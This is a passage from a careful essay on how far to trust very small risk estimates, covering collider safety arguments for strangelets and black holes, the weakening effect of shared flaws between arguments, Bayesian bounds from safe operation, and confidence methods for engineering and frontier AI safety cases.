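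*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) compares the bounds that the two groups derived for RHIC's planned ten years of operation.

| Evidence | Assumptions | Upper bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of the Moon | Least cautious | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Survival of the Moon | Intermediate | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Survival of the Moon | Most cautious | 10⁻⁵ |
| Rate of supernovae | Strangelets destroy the Earth quickly | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
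| Rate of supernovae | Strangelets destroy the Earth slowly | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

The bounds from the Moon differ by a factor of 500,000, depending on how one assumes collisions make strangelets. Kent adds that even the weakest bound requires assumptions, and that neither group estimated how likely its assumptions were to be true.

Kent also stresses that these are bounds, not estimates. The Moon's survival is evidence that the risk is below the level at which the Moon would probably have been destroyed, but it doesn't show how far below. Everything in both papers is consistent with a risk of zero, which is what current theory predicts. But Kent thinks anyone who wants to rely on a bound alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were as high as the bound allows.

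Both groups made their bounds sound more reassuring than they were. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. At their bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, the expected number of dangerous strangelets would reach one in that time, so the bound allows a high probability that RHIC would have destroyed the Earth by then. The first version of the Brookhaven review described a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

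In a note added in 2015, Kent guesses at how this happened. If cosmic rays should have produced an average of μ dangerous strangelets on the Moon, the chance that the Moon survived is e^(−μ). A near-certain disaster at RHIC would have implied a μ of at least 10,000, which makes the Moon's survival practically impossible. That may have looked like an enormous safety margin. But μ is proportional to the risk at RHIC. If that risk were one in 10,000, μ would be about 1 and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is no clear evidence against a risk of that size.

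After Kent complained, Jaffe and colleagues withdrew their reassuring descriptions, tightened their bounds by a factor of ten and said they would not try to judge what risk was acceptable. Kent considered this an adequate scientific response. He was less satisfied with Brookhaven, because he understood that the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the original report. As far as he knew, the laboratory never sought fresh approval, and its website still directed readers to the uncorrected report in April 2003.

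Kent made mistakes too. His published article gave the most cautious bound from the Moon as twice its correct value, and nobody corrected this until Johnson queried the figure more than ten years later. The note correcting it seems to contain another mistake. Kent multiplies a risk of one in 10,000 by e⁻¹ and gets one in 36,788 instead of about one in 27,183, apparently because he copied the digits of e⁻¹ (0.36788). Neither mistake affects his argument, but they show how easily a careful author writing about other people's errors can make his own.

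### Why our own survival is weak evidence

Five years after RHIC began running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out a flaw in treating our survival as evidence of safety. Suppose that vacuum decay destroys a typical region of space every 10,000 years. Almost every region would be gone, but anyone still alive would live in one that had survived. They would find their planet intact whether disasters were common or rare, so its survival alone cannot show that disasters are rare. This is an observation selection effect, in which the evidence we can have depends on our being there to collect it.

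The flaw is most serious for vacuum decay, because the bubble would travel at the speed of light, so we could never see another region destroyed before our own. For strangelets and black holes, Tegmark and Bostrom could use evidence from objects whose destruction would not necessarily have killed us. The planets from Mercury to Neptune have not collapsed, and astronomers have watched intact planets pass in front of other stars. Many stars have also survived for more than ten billion years, even though they would capture dangerous particles more readily than planets would.

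Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation to estimate the risk of vacuum decay. If disasters strike at random and on average once in a time τ, a region of space survives for a time t with probability e^(−t/τ). When τ is short, few regions last long, and nearly all observers should find themselves on planets that formed early. The Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom combined this date with a model of how often habitable planets form and concluded with 99.9% confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years, which makes the natural risk less than about one in a billion per year. The Brookhaven review suggested that natural events would trigger any such disaster at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion (10⁻¹²) per year.

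This is about 2,000 times lower than the annual bound from supernovae. Correcting a flaw in the argument had apparently made the risk look smaller.

Within weeks, Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* (2005) that the new argument also contained a fundamental error. He argues that the date of the Earth's formation provides no evidence about disasters that can only strike existing planets. An asteroid cannot destroy a planet that has not formed yet, and a strangelet that arrived too early would probably be gone by the time the planet formed. If disasters strike existing planets at a constant rate, a planet that formed late has the same chance of surviving its first four billion years as one that formed early.

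The extended version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper, in which they thank Kent and others for spotting loopholes, largely avoids this objection. It uses the formation date only for disasters that the evidence from planets and stars doesn't cover, mainly vacuum decay, which would also ruin a region before any planets formed there. Kent's other objection is harder to answer. He points out that, on sufficiently cautious assumptions, the Brookhaven review shows only that natural disasters are ten times as likely as artificial ones. The bound is then one in ten billion per year, a hundred times weaker than one in a trillion. To justify the lower figure, someone would have to show that the probability of those assumptions being true is far below one in a trillion, and Kent found no good argument for that.

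Ord and colleagues consider the gap closed, but they warn that the fix depends on reasoning about observers and on a complex model of planet formation. Given Kent's objection, I trust the direction of the correction more than the figure.

### Three grounds for thinking black holes harmless

The argument that colliders would not make black holes changed more than the other safety arguments. In 1999, Jaffe and colleagues calculated how close RHIC would come to making one, on a scale where 1 means a black hole forms, and got 10⁻²² even with assumptions that strongly favoured black holes. They also estimated the strength of quantum effects of gravity, and called it a "pipe dream" that any accelerator would bring these figures close to 1 in the foreseeable future.

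According to Johnson, two teams of theorists showed in 2001 that the LHC might be able to make black holes, contrary to the 1999 conclusion that colliders could not do so in the foreseeable future. The 1999 calculation had assumed that gravity works in three dimensions of space. If there are extra dimensions, gravity could become strong at energies the LHC would reach, and some theorists predicted as many as one black hole per second. Nobody has shown that extra dimensions exist, so the 1999 conclusion may still be true. But physicists could no longer be confident of it, because the theory behind it might be inadequate.

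In 2003 a CERN group gave a different reason for safety, that a microscopic black hole would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation. A year later, a pioneer of the theory of black-hole evaporation questioned whether this radiation occurs. CERN then stopped relying on the evaporation argument alone and commissioned new work.

*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) combines three arguments. Each argument after the first assumes that the previous one has failed.

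They first defend the claim that black holes evaporate. Hawking's original derivation relies on assumptions that seem invalid, but other physicists have reached the same result without them. More generally, in quantum mechanics a heavy object decays into lighter ones unless a conserved quantity, such as electric charge, prevents it. Ordinary matter can carry away any conserved quantity in a black hole made from ordinary particles, so the black hole should decay in around 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

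If black holes do not evaporate, the next safety argument rests on their electric charge. Most would form from collisions between quarks, which are charged, so the black holes would often be charged too. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would slow down and stop inside the Earth or the Sun. Both have survived, so stable charged black holes must be harmless. A dangerous black hole would have to lose its charge without evaporating, which would be odd because both processes depend on the same quantum principles. Giddings and Mangano know of no concrete theory in which one happens without the other.

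They then suppose that it happens anyway. A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would usually have thousands of times more energy than its mass accounts for, and would pass straight through the Earth and the Sun. The survival of the Earth and the Sun is therefore no evidence that such a black hole is harmless. But a few of the black holes made at the LHC might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them.

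How fast a trapped black hole grows depends on the distance below which extra dimensions change how gravity behaves. If this distance is less than about 20 nanometres (billionths of a metre), the Sun will die before the black hole has grown enough to endanger the Earth. If it is greater, the black hole might destroy the Earth before then, so Giddings and Mangano needed another way to rule out the danger.

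### The white-dwarf argument

Giddings and Mangano use white dwarfs to test whether dangerous black holes can exist. A white dwarf is the remnant of a star like the Sun, with roughly the Sun's mass packed into a ball about the size of the Earth.

Giddings and Mangano first calculate how many black holes cosmic rays would make by hitting a white dwarf. A strong magnetic field could keep the most energetic cosmic rays away, so they use white dwarfs with weak fields. The number also depends on what the cosmic rays are made of. At a given total energy, a heavy nucleus makes fewer black holes than a single proton, because its energy is spread over many particles. Giddings and Mangano assume most of the cosmic rays are heavy nuclei, although the evidence increasingly favoured protons.

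Next, they calculate whether the star would stop these black holes. A neutral black hole slows down only by pulling on nearby matter with its gravity and by absorbing some of that matter. The Earth is not dense enough to stop one this way, but a white dwarf is.

A black hole that stops inside the star then starts to grow. Giddings and Mangano assume the slowest possible growth in the star and the fastest possible growth in the Earth, so that any error should exaggerate the danger. They find that if gravity changes at a distance of more than about 1.5 nanometres, the black hole would destroy the white dwarf well within a billion years or so. Astronomers have observed older white dwarfs, so stable black holes of that kind cannot exist.

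Black holes would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth if the distance is below 20 nanometres, and the survival of white dwarfs rules them out if it is above 1.5 nanometres. Both arguments apply between 1.5 and 20 nanometres, so a modest error in either limit would not leave a gap. Giddings and Mangano support the conclusion with a similar argument about neutron stars, which are even denser.

They conclude that there is "no risk of any significance whatsoever" and do not give a probability. Ord and colleagues praise the paper's structure because each argument covers part of the uncertainty that the previous one leaves. Combining arguments in this way lowers the residual risk less if one mistake could defeat several of them.

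### Plaga's challenge

The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga replied within weeks with *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008). He argues that Giddings and Mangano considered black holes that evaporate immediately and black holes that never evaporate, but left out those that evaporate slowly. He does not claim that they made any technical mistakes.

He adopts a published model in which a tiny black hole gives off only weak radiation, which gets stronger as the black hole grows. In his example, a black hole inside the Earth reaches a mass of about a kilogram in a few thousandths of a second. By then its radiation is strong enough to hold back the surrounding matter, so it absorbs matter only as fast as it radiates energy. It would stay at that mass almost indefinitely and release about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, roughly 1,300 times the heat that flows out of the Earth's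 interior, or the energy of a 12-megaton bomb every second.

The same black hole at the centre of a white dwarf would hardly affect the star. It would give off only about a ten-thousandth of the energy that the star already loses as it cools, too little for astronomers to detect. In Plaga's example, a black hole could therefore be catastrophic for the Earth and leave every white dwarf intact, which contradicts the assumption that whatever destroys a planet must also destroy a star.

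Plaga raises a separate doubt about the white dwarf argument. Giddings and Mangano assume that black holes have a mass at least three times a certain minimum energy scale, because their methods are reliable only above that mass. Plaga points out that this assumption doesn't prevent lighter ones from forming. Physicists cannot calculate how the lighter ones would behave, and they might pass through a white dwarf as others pass through the Earth.

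Giddings and Mangano criticized Plaga's paper in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008), and Plaga responded in an appendix to a later version. According to Johnson, Giddings and Mangano addressed some of Plaga's arguments but not all of them.

Plaga's scenario works only if there is an extra dimension of a suitable size, the model of slow evaporation is correct, and a black hole loses its charge quickly and then stops inside the Earth. That makes it a possible flaw in the 2008 argument rather than a reason to expect a disaster. His doubt about the lightest black holes seems more general to me, because it doesn't depend on a particular model of evaporation.

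### Why the conclusion survived when the arguments did not

Critics have raised serious objections to most of these arguments, but no critic has shown that colliders are dangerous. One possible explanation is that colliders are safe and physicists have several good reasons to think so, which they sometimes express badly. Another is that physicists kept looking for arguments until they found one that supported the answer they wanted.

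Johnson leans towards the second explanation, though he does not claim that the LHC is dangerous. The five members of the group that CERN set up in 2007 to assess the LHC's safety, including Mangano, were all physicists from its own theory division. Giddings expected to take up a visiting position there. In 2010 John Ellis, a CERN theorist who had worked on a safety report, told *Physics World* that there was no scientific motivation for such reviews and called them "a foregone conclusion". He said the answer always relied on cosmic rays, but the public had a right to see CERN demonstrate that the arguments were valid.

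If the conclusion was foregone, the publication of a reassuring report is not evidence of safety, and readers have to judge its arguments. The arguments in the 2008 paper are more credible than Ellis's remark might suggest. Giddings and Mangano showed that neutral black holes could pass through the Earth and Sun, which invalidated the simplest version of the cosmic-ray argument. They also reported that some stable black holes might consume the Earth uncomfortably fast. Their argument then depended on astronomers having found old white dwarfs with weak magnetic fields, which was outside their control.

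This history doesn't directly give the probability that a safety argument is flawed. The objections to the arguments about supernovae, the Earth's formation date and evaporation would suggest that most collider safety arguments are flawed, but critics examined these arguments unusually closely. Many of the flaws also left other reasons for safety in place, which lowers the probability of catastrophe if an argument is flawed.

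The 2001 change is the most worrying because it concerned the danger itself. New theories had made it more plausible that colliders could produce black holes, just after experts had ruled this out for the foreseeable future. The very small number that the 1999 review gave for RHIC did not indicate how soon the theory behind it might change.

### The LHC in operation, and larger colliders

CERN's published assurance on black holes is still based on the 2008 work. Plaga notes that the safety group's conclusions about black holes rest entirely on Giddings and Mangano's paper, so a flaw in that paper would also be a flaw in the official report.

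The LHC ran at up to 8 TeV until 2015, when it began colliding protons at 13 TeV, close to its design energy. It has since run for years without a disaster. Setting aside the observation selection effect, this is good evidence against a disaster that is both likely and quick. It is much weaker evidence against a black hole that takes thousands of years to grow, and a few years of safe running can do little to confirm that the risk is as low as one in a billion.

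The accidents that did happen were ordinary engineering failures, unrelated to black holes. In 2007 a magnet unit exploded during a test. Its designers had overlooked a "very simple balance of forces", according to the director of the laboratory that built it, and four engineering reviews had missed the error. In 2008, soon after the launch, a faulty electrical connection damaged 53 magnet units. The first accident shows that several rounds of expert review can miss a simple mistake.

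A more powerful collider would need its own calculations. CERN has studied a successor that would collide protons at around 100 TeV, about seven times the LHC's energy. The energy a cosmic ray needs to match a collider rises with the square of the collision energy, so matching the successor would take about 50 times as much energy as matching the LHC. The most energetic cosmic rays exceed this by a factor of about 20, so such collisions still occur naturally, but much less often than those at the LHC's energy. Physicists would also have to check that white dwarfs could stop the heavier black holes it might produce.

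The supernova argument weakens faster. Dar and colleagues calculated that it gives the LHC's collisions between lead nuclei a safety margin about 53,000 times smaller than RHIC's. This raises the upper bound on the risk from 2 × 10⁻⁹ to about one in 10,000 per year. By the same formula, the bound would be about 5% per year for a machine that made as many lead collisions at seven times the LHC's energy. The argument would then offer no useful reassurance, even though the actual risk would be far below 5%.

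Dar and colleagues anticipated this problem and suggested basing the bound on iron, which is far more common than lead in cosmic rays. If iron nuclei make strangelets at least as readily as lead nuclei do, the bound improves by a factor of about 10¹¹. But that assumption depends on a theory of how strangelets form, and the original argument was designed to avoid relying on one.

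## How further arguments, checks and safe operation lower the residual risk

In the one-in-a-billion example, the residual risk was one in a million because the reader gave the team's argument a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. Refining the team's calculation hardly changed this risk. A second argument, a good check or a record of safe use can lower it, though usually by less than one might expect.

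### Two arguments for the same conclusion

Suppose a physicist argues from theory that an experiment is safe, and an astronomer reaches the same conclusion by observing stars. Each argument has a flaw probability of one in a thousand. The reader loses all support for safety only if both are flawed, and the chance of that is

P(both flawed) = P(theory argument flawed) × P(star argument flawed | theory argument flawed)

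If the flaws are independent, a flaw in the theory argument does not make a flaw in the star argument more likely. The chance of a flaw in the star argument is then still one in a thousand, so the chance that both arguments are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe when both are flawed is one in a thousand, as in the original example, the residual risk falls from one in a million to one in a billion.

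Now suppose that one flaw in ten is shared, meaning that the same mistake defeats both arguments. The chance that both are flawed becomes

(10⁻³ × 0.1) + (10⁻³ × 0.9)² ≈ 10⁻⁴

The first term is the chance of a shared flaw, and the second is the chance that each argument has a separate flaw. Shared flaws account for more than 99% of the total, though only a tenth of the flaws in either argument are shared.

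| Flaws that defeat both arguments | Chance that both are flawed | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 91 million |
| 10% | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10 million |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |

A third argument helps very little if the flaws shared by the first two defeat it too. Suppose each argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If the flaws were fully independent, the chance that all three fail would be one in a billion. If one flaw in ten defeats all three, the chance stays at about one in 10,000, the same as with two arguments. If the third argument was unaffected by nine-tenths of those shared flaws, the chance would fall to about one in 100,000. So a reader who wants more assurance should look for an argument that relies on different things, even if it is weaker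 than the others.

The table keeps the risk of catastrophe at one in a thousand whenever both arguments fail, which may be too low when they share a flaw. We would learn little about the hazard from an arithmetic mistake in each paper, but if the physics behind both is wrong, that could be the reason the experiment is dangerous.

### Where shared flaws come from

Arguments often use the same data. Two separately written orbit programs will both go wrong if they use observations from one badly calibrated telescope.

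The arguments may also depend on the same theory or way of reasoning. For instance, observer selection weakens every argument that treats our own survival as evidence that a disaster such as vacuum decay is unlikely.

Authors tend to repeat their misunderstandings from one argument to the next. Wishful thinking may also produce the same error in separate arguments. If every team that writes about an experiment wants it to go ahead, their papers may all understate the risk, even if the teams never speak to each other.

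Dependence between arguments can occasionally help, because two arguments that cannot easily fail together are better than two independent ones. Such pairs are hard to find, but Giddings and Mangano's three-part argument about black holes contains one. If quantum theory failed in a way that stopped black holes from evaporating, they would probably also keep their electric charge, so the argument from charge would still hold.

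### Engineers' experience with a second leg

Safety engineers call an argument with several separate lines of support "multi-legged". A British defence standard suggested using a logical proof that the software is correct as one leg and statistical testing as the other. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) calculates how much confidence the second leg adds.

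In their example, engineers want to claim that a safety system fails less than once in 1,000 demands (occasions when the system has to act). For the testing leg, they run 4,602 realistic test cases and see no failures. This requires an oracle, which is a means of deciding whether each response was right. For the proof leg, they prove mathematically that the program meets its specification.

The testing leg may fail because a faulty oracle passes wrong responses, and the verification leg may fail because a faulty specification requires the wrong behaviour. The people who build the oracle usually work from the specification, so one mistake in it can invalidate both legs.

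Littlewood and Wright calculate how much doubt about the claim remains after both legs succeed, given a 20% chance that the specification is wrong. The figures for the two extreme cases in this table are theirs, and the rest follow from their formula.

| How often a wrong specification also spoils the oracle | Remaining doubt about the claim |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.022% |
| One time in ten | 1.2% |
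| Half the time | 5.5% |
| Always | 9.8% |

The engineers have the same proof and the same clean test results in every row. Only the link between the two weak points changes, yet the doubt varies by a factor of more than 400. Sharing even one mistake in ten raises the doubt more than fiftyfold.

Multiplying the doubts as if they were independent can therefore give a badly misleading answer. In another of their examples, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 12%. Multiplication gives 1.4%, but the correct figure for both together is 4.5%, which is still a large improvement over either alone. With a stronger link between specification and oracle, the proof alone leaves a doubt of 12%, the tests alone leave 7.4%, and both together leave 6.2%, so an engineer who already had the tests would gain very little from the proof.

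Adding a second successful line of argument can even reduce confidence in a claim. Suppose an engineer is initially 80% confident. A successful proof alone would raise that to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure would raise it to 99.96%. With both, the engineer would be only 96.7% confident, so adding the proof to the tests increases the doubt from about 0.04% to 3.3%.

The engineer in this case thinks almost no program perfectly matches a correct specification, and the model conservatively assumes that a proof always succeeds when the specification is wrong. A successful proof therefore raises the probability that the specification is wrong from about 0.04% to 3.7%. If the specification is wrong, the oracle probably is too, and the clean test results are much weaker evidence.

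Littlewood and Wright admit that some of the beliefs in this example look unrealistic, and do not claim that real experts would ever be in this position. But the mechanism is familiar outside engineering. An author who learns that a referee approves every paper has little reason to take confidence from that referee's approvals, including earlier ones.

The researchers had expected arguments to behave like backup equipment. A safety system that works whenever either of its two channels works is always at least as reliable as its better channel. They conclude that arguments offer no such guarantee. They also note that studies have found independence "extremely elusive" even in duplicated systems.

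### Which checks catch which flaws

When an argument passes a check, the probability that it is flawed falls by an amount that depends on the share of flaws the check would catch. If a check would catch 90% of flaws, passing it lowers a small flaw probability about tenfold. But no single check catches 90% of every kind of flaw, because a flaw can be in the theory, the model or the calculation.

| Check | Flaws it catches well | Flaws it tends to miss |
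|---|---|---|
| Replication by another team | Slips in arithmetic, code and data handling | Mistakes in a theory or model that both teams accept |
| Separate teams for and against | Neglected dangers and convenient assumptions | Facts that nobody knows yet |
| Machine-checked proof | Invalid steps and unstated assumptions | Formulas that describe the world wrongly |
| Tests on smaller, commoner events | Models that predict badly | Effects that appear only on a larger scale |

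Replication works best when the second team starts from the original problem. A team that reruns the first team's program will reproduce its bugs. If a separate group had independently calculated the effect of the Mars Climate Orbiter's thrusters, it would probably have noticed that Lockheed Martin's numbers were in the wrong units. A team that collects its own data can also catch faulty measurements. The British nuclear industry's safety principles of 2006, which Bishop and colleagues quote, require a team independent of the suppliers to check the finished software, preferably by different methods.

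A better remedy for wishful thinking is to have one team argue that an activity is safe and another argue that it is dangerous. The opposing team has a reason to look for whatever the defenders left out, as Plaga did when he proposed black holes that evaporate slowly. But it cannot find what nobody knows yet, and a team opposed to Lord Kelvin in the 1860s would not have known about radioactivity either. An opposing team also has a motive to exaggerate, so somebody has to judge which of its objections are serious, because the number of objections does not show how dangerous the activity is.

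In a machine-checked proof, a computer confirms that each step follows from the stated axioms and earlier steps. This nearly eliminates errors of deduction, and it forces authors to write down assumptions that a human reader would supply without noticing. But the computer cannot check whether the axioms describe the real world. Like Hamming, it could have confirmed the arithmetic about igniting the atmosphere but not the physics. People can also make mistakes when they translate a problem into a formal language.

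Tests on smaller events can reveal errors in a model. Astronomers can't test a prediction about an asteroid impact by waiting for many impacts, but they can use the same model to predict where thousands of harmless asteroids will be next month, and soon find out if the model is bad. A smaller explosion with the same kind of lithium might have revealed the reaction that the designers of Castle Bravo left out. However, a model that works for small events may fail for large ones, and the catastrophe is usually far outside the tested range.

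The reader in an earlier example had a 0.1% doubt about the theory, a 1% doubt about the model and a 0.3% doubt about the calculation, or about 1.4% in total. Suppose replication would catch nine out of ten calculation errors. If it finds none, the total falls only to about 1.1%. If tests on small events would catch nine out of ten bad models, passing them lowers the total to about 0.5%. Doing both lowers it to about 0.23%, and nearly half of what remains is doubt about the theory, which neither check tests. Repeating the same checks would then lower the total very little.

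The checks themselves may be poor. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) models a testing process in which an incorrect program has a 33% chance of passing, largely because the oracle, which judges whether the program's output is correct, is often wrong. If the engineers first make sure that the specification is clear enough to test against, that chance falls to 13%. The doubt that remains after a successful test falls from 0.51% to 0.15%, although the tests are no longer or harder. Bloomfield and Rushby say that they made up the probabilities, so the example only illustrates why it can be worth improving a check before running it again.

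### What a record of safe use adds

Many systems become safer to rely on the longer they run without failing, because a badly flawed system would probably have failed already. At Sizewell B, where experts had disagreed about the protection software, later testing under realistic conditions gave high confidence that the failure rate was below one in 1,000.

To see how much each safe use helps, suppose an assessor claims, with confidence p, that a system has probability q of failing on each use. Let z be the probability of failure on each use if the claim is false. Before the system has run, the most cautious assumption is that z is 1, which gives the very high worst-case bound described earlier. A single safe use rules out z = 1, so the assessor needs a new worst case.

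Bishop and colleagues proved in 2011 that the most pessimistic beliefs consistent with the assessor's statement always give the failure probability just two possible values, q with probability p and z with probability 1 − p. This leaves only the worst value of z to find.

The chance of n safe uses in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ in one case and (1 − z)ⁿ in the other. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of failure on the next use is

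[p q (1 − q)ⁿ + (1 − p) z (1 − z)ⁿ] / [p (1 − q)ⁿ + (1 − p)(1 − z)ⁿ]

Let d = z − q, which is how much worse the system is than claimed. Subtracting q from the expression, and dividing the top and bottom by (1 − q)ⁿ, shows how far the probability is above q:

(1 − p) d r / [p + (1 − p) r], where r = [(1 − z)/(1 − q)]ⁿ

Two steps simplify this, and both can only make it larger. One is to drop (1 − p) r from the bottom. The other is to replace r with e^(−nd), where e is about 2.718. The result is

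[(1 − p)/p] × d e^(−nd)

If d is tiny, this is small because the system is hardly worse than claimed. If d is large, it is small because the system would almost certainly have failed by now. The worst case is in between, at d = 1/n, where d e^(−nd) equals 1/(e·n). The assessor can therefore use the bound

P(failure on the next use) ≈ q + (1 − p)/(p·e·n)

The most worrying system after n safe uses is thus one whose failure rate is about 1/n higher than claimed, since it could easily have avoided failure in those uses by luck. The formula is slightly cautious. For 99% confidence in a failure rate of one in 2,000, followed by 50 safe uses, it gives 0.000574, while the exact bound that Bishop and colleagues calculate is 0.000573.

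In their 2024 paper, Bishop and colleagues consider an assessor who is 80% confident in a failure probability of 10⁻⁵. After 1,000 safe uses, the formula gives

10⁻⁵ + 0.2/(0.8 × 2.718 × 1,000) ≈ 10⁻⁴

So it takes about 1,000 safe uses to support a figure ten times weaker than the original claim. The table continues the calculation.

| Safe uses | Worst-case chance of failure on the next use |
|---|---|
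| 0 | 1 in 5 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 9,800 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 52,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 92,000 |

A more extreme claim would barely change the early rows. If the assessor had claimed a risk of 10⁻⁹ with the same 80% confidence, the bound after 1,000 safe uses would be about one in 11,000 instead of one in 9,800. Greater confidence would help far more. With 99% confidence in the original claim, he would need only about 40 safe uses to support a bound of one in 10,000.

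A fallback claim, which holds even if the main claim is false, lowers the bound before there is any record of safe use. Strigini notes that it stops helping after a while. By the formula, a fallback claim that the failure probability is at most one in 1,000 stops helping after about 1,000 safe uses, because the most worrying system is then one that fails less than once in 1,000 uses, which the fallback doesn't exclude.

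The bound cannot fall below q, however long the record, because the expert has said nothing about lower failure rates. Bishop and colleagues consider this too pessimistic for most experts, and show that the bound can fall below q if the expert gives some probability to the system having no faults. Take an expert who is 90% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 2,000. After 1,000 safe uses, the bound is about one in 1,900. If half of the expert's initial belief was that the system has no faults, the bound is about one in 5,400, and it continues to fall towards zero with further safe use.

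These results assume that past uses resemble future ones and that somebody notices every failure. An airliner's record on short flights in good weather is weaker evidence of its safety in storms. According to Bishop and colleagues, regulators already take some of this into account by introducing new systems in small numbers and watching for near misses as well as accidents.

### Catastrophes that can happen only once

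Safe operation is much less helpful for a global catastrophe. Suppose a reader is 99.9% confident that a collider cannot destroy the Earth, and counts a year of running as one use. Then q is zero and p is 0.999. After ten safe years, the worst-case bound for the next year is

0.001/(0.999 × 2.718 × 10) ≈ 1 in 27,000

Bringing the residual risk down to one in a billion would take about 370,000 safe years. Counting collisions instead of years doesn't help, because it vastly increases both the number of safe uses on record and the number of chances of disaster in another year of running.

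People would also have to take the risk to collect the evidence. When an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause and the manufacturer changes the design, which makes later flights safer. After a global catastrophe, there may be nobody left to learn from it. Nor can people limit the harm by starting with small numbers if a single failure would affect the whole world.

Years of safe operation may be weaker evidence than the formula suggests, because of observer selection. A slow disaster could also have begun unnoticed, which would break the assumption that somebody detects every failure. Some risks have no record of safe operation because the decision is made only once, as with a plan to deflect an asteroid on its only close approach.

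Near misses offer a partial way round this. Suppose that one in every hundred laboratory accidents of a certain kind would cause a pandemic. Then 1,000 days without such an accident at a laboratory would provide roughly as much evidence about its pandemic risk as 100,000 days without a pandemic. But the one-in-a-hundred figure could also be wrong, and near misses are no help with catastrophes that give no warning, such as vacuum decay, which has no known harmless partial version.

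### Judging confidence in safety cases

Regulators in several industries ask companies for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have proposed many ways to calculate how much confidence a safety case deserves. In one, which Bloomfield and Rushby published in December 2025 as part of a method called Assurance 2.0, reviewers first check whether the argument is logically sound, then search for reasons to doubt it, and assign probabilities only after dealing with those doubts.

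How to combine the probabilities depends on how the parts of the argument support its conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby take three parts that deserve 90%, 85% and 80% confidence and get very different answers for different kinds of support.

| How the parts support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and their doubts may be related in any way | Add the doubts | At least 55% |
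| All are needed, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| Any one would do, but they overlap completely | Take the highest confidence | 90% |
| Any one would do, and their doubts are independent | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

Adding steps that must all be right therefore weakens an argument, while adding separate reasons for the same conclusion strengthens it. One report can deserve 55% confidence and another 99.7%, even if their parts are equally good.

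Bloomfield and Rushby treat the independence of two arguments as a claim that needs its own support. Suppose that testing justifies 95% confidence that a program is free of a certain fault, and a separate analysis of the code justifies 90%. If the two arguments are independent, multiplying the doubts of 5% and 10% leaves a doubt of 0.5%, or 99.5% confidence. But if the engineers are only 90% confident that the arguments are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90%, which gives about 89.5%.

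That correction is too severe. It makes the combination worse than testing alone, as if the engineers lost all their evidence whenever the two methods overlapped. Even with complete overlap, they would still have the 95% from testing. The law of total probability then gives at least

(0.9 × 0.995) + (0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 99.05%

The remaining doubt is about 1%, which is still nearly twice the 0.5% that the engineers would get by taking independence for granted.

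The report also gives a formula for overall risk with the same form as the one for P(X). Bloomfield and Rushby cite guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency for this reasoning, so the correction has reached at least some engineering practice, though they present it as an optional supplement.

Some experts distrust all such calculations. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 methods and showed that they could produce absurd results. In one example, a system is safe only if its engineers have listed all the hazards. Reducing confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.01% lowered the calculated confidence in safety only from 90% to 86%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would give 0.009% with the lower figure, and that reviewers would have rejected such an argument before any calculation. They concede that their method, like most others, is not very sensitive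 to one weak part among many. The calculation therefore gives little protection if reviewers miss the weak part.

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of an argument that a model could not help anyone carry out cyberattacks. That part had seven components, and 95% confidence in its conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each. Reducing the doubt to one in a thousand would require about 99.99% in each. For a part of the case about withdrawing a dangerous AI function within a week, they estimated a 48% chance of detecting a new kind of attack in time, an 81% chance of then revising the safety case and a 56% chance of then taking the system offline, or about 22% for all three. They also tried using language models instead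 of a panel of experts to estimate probabilities. They leave open whether any practical method could justify the confidence needed for catastrophic harms.

Two papers from 2026 address the quality of the reasoning rather than its probability. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI developers tend to argue for safety only when they are about to release a model, whereas engineers in other industries build the case from the start of design until the system is retired. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that people under time pressure will approve safety cases they do not understand, some of them written by AI. They propose requiring decision-makers to show they can explain, challenge and revise the argument. They tried the idea on two scenarios,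 one about a fictional robotics company that wants an AI system to write its code, and devised tests of understanding for the people in charge. They have not yet given anyone the tests, so nobody knows how many flaws a decision-maker who passed would catch.

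## Whether the correction applies to itself

The case for correcting small risk estimates is also an argument, and some of its steps could be wrong. Ord and colleagues raise this objection at the end of their paper. They concede that they may have made a mistake but argue that this possibility changes little.

### A 90% doubt about the method

Their method corrects the team's estimate of 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶. Suppose, very pessimistically, that there is a 90% chance that the method is badly flawed and the reader should have taken the team's figure at face value. Averaging the two figures gives

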